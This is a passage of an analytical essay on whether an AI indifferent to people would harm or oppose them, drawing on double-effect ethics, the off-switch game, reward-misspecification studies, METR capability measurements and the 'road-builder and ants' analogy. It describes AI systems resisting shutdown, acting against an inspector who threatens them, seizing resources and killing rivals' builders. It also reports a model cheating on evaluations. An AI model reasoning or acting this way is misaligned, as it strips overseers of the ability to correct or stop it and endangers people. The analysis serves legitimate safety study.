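If the wind changed and blew the exhaust out to sea, the system would carry on as before. If the farmers drilled a new well, it would have no reason to fill the well in, as long as it had enough water of its own. But if the inspector were about to sign the closure order, the system would have a reason to stop her, so she is the only one it would actively oppose.

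The question about being unharmed can mislead when asked alone. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) reports Jonathan Bennett's argument about a bomber who attacks civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The bomber needs the civilians to seem dead only until the surrender. His plan would work just as well if they survived in deep shelters without the government knowing, but he is clearly attacking them. Similarly, the system would have everything it needed if a court overruled the inspector and she stayed unharmed. The system has a reason to make her order fail, which may or may not involve hurting her, so active opposition does not imply violence, let alone extinction.

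The question about effort is therefore the more important one. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) illustrates it with two stories. Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can talk to Mary alone. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse, although he expects one of the drunk drivers racing nearby to kill him. Bill needs Sam dead for his criminal plans. He also expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam, but he drives to the coffeehouse to do it himself if they miss. If Sam arrived safely, Jack would do nothing more, because he could still talk to Mary alone, whereas Bill "would adjust his behavior" to carry out his intentions and run Sam over.

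For an AI system, the corresponding evidence would be how it responds when something prevents the effect on people. The system has no reason to interfere if the townspeople move upwind or the farmers find other water, but it has a reason to overcome any precautions the inspector takes.

People often blur this difference in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe, which found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. An observer angry about the failed crops might well say that the system had attacked the farmers, even though the crop failure played no part in its plan.

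### Using people and removing them

The doctrine of double effect is a moral principle that philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard example, a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve.

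The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good is large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to minimize the harm. An indifferent system would meet these conditions only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war adds that an unintended killing can be nearly as bad as an intentional one when the killer is wholly indifferent to the victim. But the difference in structure between the two bombers remains, whatever one thinks of the moral principle.

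The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) made that structure more exact in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, either the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement it intends does not contribute to their harm.

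Direct agency is opportunistic when the agent uses its victims to gain something, and eliminative when it removes a problem that the victims themselves pose. The encyclopedia's entry on war gives the siege of a city as an opportunistic case, because the besiegers use the civilians' suffering to pressure their leaders. Killing enemy soldiers in battle is usually eliminative. Walen quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's criterion that an eliminative killer gains only what it could have had if the victim had been absent.

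Suppose the data centre's plan has a 90% chance of success if there are no people in the area. If the townspeople and the farmers are there but the plan somehow doesn't affect them, the chance is still 90%. If the inspector is there and free to act, it falls to 60%. Stopping her would be eliminative agency, because it can bring the chance back to 90% at most. If the system could raise the chance to 95% by forcing the townspeople to work for it, that would be opportunistic agency, because it would do better with them than without them.

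On this account, the farmers' case is like the exhaust case. The system would take the water whether or not anybody farmed there, and it has no intentions toward the farmers. Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms describes a different case, which would be opportunistic because the system uses people's bodies as raw material. The categories blur when people live on land that the system wants to build on, because moving them takes effort, so they become a small obstacle.

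Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition gets Jack and Bill the wrong way round, classifying Jack's agency as direct and Bill's as indirect. In their full version of the story, Sam swerves at the sight of Bill's flashy car and a train kills him. What Bill intended for Sam therefore never happened and did not contribute to his death. McMahan repairs the definition by making it depend on the effects an agent intends, whether or not they occur. The repair is useful for AI too, because a system that tried to stop the inspector and failed would still have opposed her.

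Philosophers mostly use these distinctions to decide which harms are hardest to justify. Lazar holds that opportunistic killing is worse than eliminative killing. Jonathan Quong uses the distinction to explain why people may kill an innocent person who threatens their lives but not an innocent bystander, and *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) objects that it isn't a sufficient explanation. An indifferent system would have no reason to follow either ranking, and would treat people as tools, obstacles or neither, depending on which gave its plan the best chance.

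### What changes when people resist

A system that is indifferent to people's welfare can still take their actions into account. It gives no weight to the farmers' crops, but the possibility that the farmers might cut the water pipe affects the plan's chance of success, just as the possibility of an earthquake does.

Minsky's machine raised its chance of a proof from 90% to 91% by taking the power grid, but only because nobody reacted. If taking the grid gave the cities a 20% chance of permanently shutting the machine down before it finished, taking it would lead to a proof only $0.8 \times 91\% \approx 73\%$ of the time, so the machine's best plan would be to leave the grid alone. But if the machine could reduce the cities' chance to 0.5% with little effort, taking the grid would lead to a proof about 90.5% of the time. Its best plan would then be to take the grid and prevent people from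 getting it back.

The machine gives no weight to human welfare in any of these calculations, and its goal never changes. It considers people only as a possible cause of failure. Their resistance protects them if the machine cannot overcome it, but a more capable machine has a reason to oppose them because they resist.

The machine has a reason to act against people as soon as it expects them to resist. If the cities lost all ability to interfere, it would gain nothing by pursuing them further, whereas a malicious machine might continue.

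### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

A system can have a reason to oppose people even if it takes nothing from them, because they can switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem of shutdown with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Like Omohundro's chess machine, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on because of its task, so it needs no instinct for self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) generalises this by treating people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, as long as the agent regards that goal as settled.

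How strong this incentive is depends heavily on how long the goal takes. If a system faces a 5% chance of shutdown each year, its chance of running for 20 years without interruption is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So a project that needs 20 uninterrupted years would fail almost two times in three, even if the system made no mistakes. Cutting the yearly chance of interruption to 1% would more than double the chance of finishing, to 82%. Few other improvements are likely to help that much.

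For a ten-minute coffee errand, the same yearly rate implies about a one-in-a-million chance of interruption. Almost any precaution would do more harm than good, even if it only made the coffee slightly colder. Russell's robot would have little reason to protect itself routinely, but a much stronger reason if it saw somebody reaching for the switch. Goals whose results accumulate over time fall somewhere in between. A paperclip factory with a 5% yearly chance of closure can expect about 12 full years of production out of 20.

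These figures apply only if shutdown ends all progress towards the goal. A system would lose little from shutdown if its operators planned to restart it the next day, or to replace it with another system with the same goal. The figures also leave out what the system could lose by resisting, which could be a lot if a failed attempt made shutdown certain.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to remove the incentive directly by looking for an addition to a robot's utility function that would make it permit shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they achieved was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, and so had no reason either to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

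### Soares on fuel and rivals

Soares has argued for the strongest conclusion, that a superintelligence truly indifferent to people would kill them all. He gives one argument about resources and another about rivals.

The resource argument holds even if the system has no use for human bodies. If it surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect its energy, or took the Sun apart, the Earth would freeze. Soares also thinks the system would burn living things for fuel, since it could take their energy as well as the Sun's. Getting energy sooner might allow it to reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range. This gives the system a reason to hurry, which the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's region model lacked.

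A parable by Soares, reprinted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes both kinds of death. The AI burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and it pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently. In Quinn's terms, burning people is opportunistic, while the loss of sunlight is a side effect. Neither requires the AI to oppose anyone, although people would presumably try to stop it. The argument assumes engineering on the scale of a star, so we can infer little from it about systems only somewhat more capable than people.

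Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first even if people alone could not. The first system would then have a reason to prevent them from building it. The argument does not depend on engineering in space, and it applies even if people have nothing that the system could use.

The system could, however, try to prevent people from building a rival without killing them. Soares thinks that killing everyone would probably be easier than making all of the system's infrastructure safe against whatever people built next, or than monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitoring. He could be wrong. If building a superintelligence takes enormous data centres and rare equipment, controlling those might be enough, but if a small group could do it with ordinary computers, monitoring would be much harder.

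If the options were almost equally good for the AI, even slight concern for people could reverse its choice, and Soares responds separately to the suggestion that an AI might have such concern. The rival argument seems to me a fairly persuasive reason to expect opposition, but a much less conclusive reason to expect extinction.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an important exception to the shutdown incentive. In their game, a robot is considering an action $a$ that is worth $U_a$ to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about $U_a$, while the person knows it. The robot can do one of three things:

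- Act immediately, which is worth $U_a$.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth $U_a$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the person allows the action. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

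A rational person allows the action exactly when it does no harm. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that $\Delta$ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For example, take a robot that gives the action an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. (These numbers, and those in the table below, are illustrative.)

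The robot benefits from waiting because it can learn about its own goal from the person's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting would be no better for the robot than the best of its other options.

This reasoning does not apply to an indifferent system. A paperclip maximiser might defer to somebody who knew more about making paperclips, but only on that subject. If a city switches off Minsky's machine because the lights have gone out, that decision gives the machine no information about the Riemann hypothesis. The off-switch game therefore gives designers a way to avoid building a system that opposes them, but it does not show that an indifferent system would accept shutdown.

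### How much human error the robot can accept

Even a robot that aims at the person's good will defer only under certain conditions, one of which is that the person makes good enough decisions. For the same two possible values, 10 and −20, the table shows how often the person could decide wrongly before the robot would do better by acting immediately.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
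|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As the robot becomes more confident about what the person wants, it has less reason to tolerate the person's mistakes. In the extreme case, the paper proves that a robot certain of the person's preferences will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken about a person's preferences would also refuse to defer to a sensible adult.

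The table assumes that the person errs equally often whatever is at stake. In the paper's own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when the stakes are higher:

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means the person is less reliable. The robot's incentive to defer is again strongest when the robot is uncertain and the person is reliable.

Later work has examined these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot will defer, however. The model also assumes that the human and the robot start with the same beliefs and interact only once, and the paper describes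 both assumptions as doubtful in practice.

Garber and colleagues relaxed a different assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their result as showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, if a robot knows it is halfway through repairing a gas leak and its operator does not, continuing to work might be better by the operator's own standards. But an operator who cannot see what the robot sees may be unable to tell this case from one in which the robot is wrong.

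The robot's model of people can also be wrong from the start. *The Veto Variable* reports Carey's finding that an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's rationality or values can resist correction, even within the framework meant to prevent this. Designers would therefore have to give the robot approximately correct beliefs about people as well as the right kind of goal.

Uncertainty may not be the only way to make a system accept shutdown. *The Oversight Game* mentions an alternative by Nayebi (2025), a lexicographic utility framework in which the agent ranks its objectives and never trades a higher one for any amount of a lower one. Nayebi proves that such an agent can meet formal criteria for accepting correction without being uncertain about what people prefer.

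## What greater capability changes

Minsky's machine had no reason to take the power grid from cities that could fight back until it could stop them from shutting it down. Its greater capability gave it that reason, and premise 4 assumes the system is capable enough to get its way.

The capability required depends on what stands in the way. The data centre can make the townspeople ill by running any working gas turbine. To keep the reservoir's water, it has to prevail over some farmers, and to stay open, it has to defeat an inspector backed by a county government. To hold the world's energy supply against everyone, a system would have to be stronger than humanity collectively. Premise 4 is therefore easy to satisfy for some side effects and very hard to satisfy for a seizure of everything.

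The common premise that capable systems would achieve their goals more reliably than people achieve theirs matters only where those goals compete. A program that factors numbers very reliably, for example, doesn't threaten people, because factoring numbers doesn't interfere with their goals.

### Four effects of capability

More capability gives a system more options. In the regional model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, new technology might let an agent act in a region it could not reach before. An agent with extra options can still carry out any of its old plans, so its best achievable score never falls. But its new best plan may ruin people, even if the old one did not.

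A more capable system also searches its existing options better. Suppose one plan in a thousand scores far better than the rest because it takes something people need. A system that examines ten plans at random has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. One that examines a thousand has a 63% chance, and one that examines ten thousand will almost certainly find one. A system indifferent to people will adopt the plan if it finds it.

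Greater capability can also reduce a system's dependence on human help. A system running in the data centre needs technicians to replace failed disks and crews to maintain the gas pipeline, so it has a reason to keep those people alive and willing to work, however little it cares about their welfare. If robots could do the work, that reason would disappear. Replacing the workers would also remove a safeguard, because people who work on a plan can notice where it is heading and refuse to continue.

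Finally, a more capable system succeeds more often against resistance. That success depends as much on the opponent as on the system, whereas better search would help even without an opponent.

A system can have some of these advantages without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the rest. A chess program searches well enough to beat strong players, but it can't obtain its own electricity or stop its owner from unplugging it.

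### A result easier to predict than the moves

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Cortese and others object that a superintelligent system would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say what it would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that someone playing chess against a much stronger program can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But that person can still predict with great confidence that the program will win.

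Chess ratings make this precise. Under the Elo system, which estimates players' strength from their results, a player with a lead of $d$ rating points has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts 1/2. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player's expected total drops from about nine points to about one. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the program Stockfish relies on a very large lead of this kind.

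Predicting what result a system will achieve requires knowing its goal. Programmers built Stockfish to win at chess, so people know to expect a win. If nobody knows a system's goal, an observer can predict at most convergent instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. Chess also gives both sides equal forces and fixed rules, which real conflicts rarely have.

### Small errors in long plans

Long plans magnify small differences in reliability. If every one of $n$ steps has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the plan succeeds with probability $p^n$:

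| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable in individual steps, but it can turn a 100-step plan that usually fails into one that usually works. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in what a system can accomplish.

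The calculation is too harsh because it treats every slip as fatal. A system that is 99% reliable at each step but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its slips does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable. People make mistakes constantly, and they finish long projects largely because colleagues, checklists and second drafts catch most of those mistakes. A fair comparison between machines and people has to include this correction on both sides, as well as opponents who may exploit a slip before anyone can repair it.

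### Stronger agents with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a better optimiser pursues an incomplete goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their four simulations covered road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these simulations and paired each with a "true" reward representing what the designers wanted. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy rewards and scored them on both rewards. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

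For five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt, because beyond some size the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

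Pan and colleagues checked that the effect didn't depend only on network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much as in the recommender example. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed roughly constant.

The other four proxies did no such harm. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. The count of five also depends partly on what one takes the true goal to be. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the paper took cost as the true reward. A patient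 who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

Most of the faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even in the trained agents, so a designer who checked for that correlation would have found nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they evaluated did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

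Later work supports the general pattern more than it supports an abrupt change. Gao and colleagues found smooth, predictable curves in their work on reward models. Marklund and colleagues describe the usual result of a flawed reward as "benign but unintended behavior", which counts against the idea that every such flaw leads to disaster.

Much more capable systems still exploit faulty scoring. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR thinks prompt wording also affects how often models cheat, so one high rate doesn't establish a trend.

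### How reliable present systems are

The best-known measurements of reliability on long tasks also come from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

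METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that takes its figures second-hand from The Information. The length of task that models can finish reportedly doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the task length at which models succeed half the time.

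Horizons are much shorter when the required reliability is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Early estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. The 50% estimate fell to about 12 hours after METR corrected a mistake in its method. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks.

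For long plans, even an 80% success rate is low. Extending a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This extrapolation is crude, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

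The failures are also less random than the table of steps implies. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails the same task on every attempt is missing some ability, so trying again won't help.

METR gives several warnings about these numbers. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human experts start without the background knowledge an employee would have. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used until the November update. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Success on these self-contained tasks is also weak evidence of success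 against people who resist, so the horizons are relevant to only part of premise 4.

### Uneven abilities and human advantages

An AI system can be much better at some tasks than at others, so treating capability as a single quantity makes premise 4 look easier to satisfy than it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents improved from a 23% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours in March to 46% in October. But the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening.

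Unevenness matters because a plan can fail at its weakest step. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and a tenth has a 25% chance, the whole plan succeeds only 23% of the time. A system with one serious weakness is much less dangerous than its average score suggests if its plan needs the weak skill and it can't avoid that step or get someone else to do it. But a system with poor judgement might be excellent at breaking into computers, and you couldn't tell that from its low average score. The objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from one benchmark, but a weaker reason to doubt the conditional claim, which concerns a system that already has the abilities it needs.

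People also start with large advantages. They own the power stations, run the courts and armies, and have physical access to the computers that AI systems run on. A chess player who would almost certainly win from the usual starting position may still lose if they begin without a queen. On this view, comparing one AI system with one person is misleading, because the system would face institutions that combine the abilities of millions of people.

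Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly concede this. They think cooperating with people would be a machine's easiest way to get resources unless it was much more powerful than "the human race in aggregate". The usual reply is that people may give their advantages away. A company that lets an AI system run its data centres, bank accounts and security has given up several of them before any conflict starts. Institutions can also be slow to act together, and cities that could easily cut off Minsky's machine might still be arguing when it finished its defences. The objection looks strong against a sudden victory by a system only somewhat more capable than people, but weaker once people depend on the system.

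### When avoiding harm gets cheaper

Greater capability might instead make people safer, because a better engineer can often get the same result with less damage. A more capable system might find a way to cool the data centre without using the reservoir. If the new method also worked better for the system, the farmers would keep their water by luck, much as the better Riverraid pilots happened to raise the game score.

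But a strictly indifferent system would still take the farmers' water for the slightest gain in its chance of success, so an easier alternative changes its behaviour only if sparing the farmers doesn't lower that chance at all. An easier alternative has more effect on a system that cares slightly about people, or that must answer to somebody who does.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The physicist and AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) has proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, so more capable systems might not pursue goals steadily. He argues that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex.

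His evidence was a survey in which separate groups ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Higher rankings for intelligence went with lower rankings for coherence. These rankings are subjective, and an organisation may seem less coherent than an ant partly because people know more about the organisation's internal disagreements.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced the impressions with measurements. They split a model's errors into bias, which is consistent error, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

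$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Suppose two thermostats are meant to hold a room at 20 degrees. One always holds it at 25, and the other holds it at 15 half the time and 25 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 25. The second has an error-incoherence of 1, while the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and behaves like a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

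The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. On a given science question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the extra time that harder questions take does not fully explain the pattern.

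Model size had mixed effects, so the experiments don't confirm the hypothesis in its simple form. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate an optimiser descending a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it steadily. From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

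The reply *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence is only a share of the error, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost perfectly incoherent while hardly ever making a mistake. A rock would score as perfectly coherent. The measure therefore can't show that a system is too erratic to be dangerous, and the "Hot Mess" paper notes that a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at once. The reply also objects that the paper basically rules out deceptively scheming systems by assumption.

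*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical response to Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein grants that humans are a hot mess, yet humans have cleared most of the land they wanted to farm. A system doesn't have to be more coherent than its victims to harm them, and an erratic one that controls a power grid could do plenty of damage. Incoherence would be a bigger obstacle to a patient campaign to disable everyone who might interfere, because the system would have to keep to one goal over a great many steps.

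Developers may also be able to reduce this problem. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They doubt that this would work for an agent in the world, which often can't undo an action and try again, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help. They also argue that systems that optimise for a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. Programs that play good chess are also vanishingly rare among all possible programs, but developers still build them because they look for them.

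The experiments also leave out the failure that premise 1 describes. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks had no meaningful errors. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the error in the objective would come to dominate as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink towards zero. A more capable system would then make fewer mistakes in pursuing the wrong goal.

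## The comparison with road-builders and ants

People destroy anthills when they build roads, although hardly anyone hates ants. Writers on AI often use this fact to explain how an indifferent system could do enormous damage. Unlike Minsky's machine or the paperclip maximiser, road-building really happens, so we can check the comparison against what builders do.

### From Wells's Martians to Musk's road

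H. G. Wells used ants this way in *The War of the Worlds*, which was serialized in a magazine in 1897 and published as a novel in 1898. In the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill*, an artilleryman says that the Martian invasion was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants, he says, build their cities and fight their own wars until people want them out of the way. He then adds that people are "eatable ants", which spoils the comparison, because the Martians want people as food, whereas a builder has no use for ants. In Quinn's terms, the Martians' agency is opportunistic.

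The version with a dam may come from the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), written for the website Edge, lists eight ill-informed views about AI. One is that there is nothing to fear because AI isn't intrinsically malevolent. Tegmark agrees that it isn't, but replies that an AI's goals may one day clash with ours. He writes that people don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

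Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which UPI (2015) reported on 8 October. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher of AI had complained that students kept bringing up the Terminator, when the real danger was software without motives that ruthlessly optimised a function people had written. Hawking largely agreed and said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He added that you are probably not an evil ant-hater, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, and his passage and Tegmark's end in the same five words, so one probably borrowed from the other. Edge normally publishes its annual collection in January, which would put Tegmark first. The institute's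 own introduction to the subject, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Hawking's answer almost word for word.

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris used a building instead of a dam in the comparison in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. Harris (2016) said that people don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them, for example by stepping over them on the pavement. But when their presence seriously conflicts with a human goal, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm".

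The road-building comparison comes from Elon Musk, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reports that Musk promoted the film on Twitter on 6 April 2018. In the passage, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, Musk says that if an AI has a goal and humanity happens to be in the way, it will destroy humanity as a matter of course, with no hard feelings. He compares this to building a road through an anthill: "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road. So, goodbye, anthill."

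### Five parts and five premises

Each part of the story matches one of the premises of the argument about AI.

| Part of the story | What it stands for | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| The weight the builder gives to ants | The weight a capable AI system gives to human welfare | 1 |
| The builder, who picks whatever route suits the road | A system that chooses actions by their effect on its goal | 2 |
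| The road, which needs the land under the anthill | A goal that needs things people depend on | 3 |
| The gap in ability between builder and ants | The system's power to get its way | 4 |
| The ants, which have nothing to offer and nobody to defend them | People without trade, law or anyone's care to protect them | 5 |

The comparison is most useful for premise 1. Builders can learn a great deal about ants without having to care about them. A builder who never noticed the anthill would be ignorant rather than indifferent, but in Tegmark's longer version, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the person in charge of the dam discovers the anthill just before turning the water on, and the ants are still out of luck. Tegmark's explanation is that the two sides' goals weren't aligned and that the person was more powerful than the ants. These reasons correspond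 roughly to premises 3 and 4.

The story relies on a coincidence for premise 3. Musk's anthill "happens to be in the way", and a road half a mile to the east would have missed it. The argument about AI needs a reason to expect such conflicts regularly. Hawking gave one in the same Reddit session, when a biologist objected that living things compete for resources only because natural selection has shaped them to reproduce. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but cited Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent one would probably seek resources anyway.

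The phrase "in the way" can also mislead, because it makes the anthill sound like an obstacle. A bulldozer goes through an anthill about as easily as through bare soil, so the road would hardly be easier to build without the ants. The ants are more like the farmers who lost their reservoir to the data centre, because the builder takes something they need.

Trade and law don't come up in these versions, so premise 5 goes unstated. The audience probably grants it without noticing, because ants have no legal recourse against road-builders.

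### What the comparison can prove

Tegmark and Hawking were both answering people who associated dangerous AI with evil AI. A flooded anthill is a counterexample to the claim that only a hostile agent would destroy another, however much AI systems differ from dam-builders.

Whether the builder is indifferent to ants or hates them makes no difference to the ants under the road, but it matters a great deal to the ants in the next field, because a builder who hated ants would go there too. It also matters to anyone who wants to change the builder's mind. Suppose one route costs \$10 million and destroys 50 nests, and another costs \$10.1 million and destroys none. An indifferent builder takes the first, but would switch if he came to value each nest at just over \$2,000. He would also take the second route if it cost a dollar less than the first, whereas a builder who hated ants might pay extra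 to destroy the nests.

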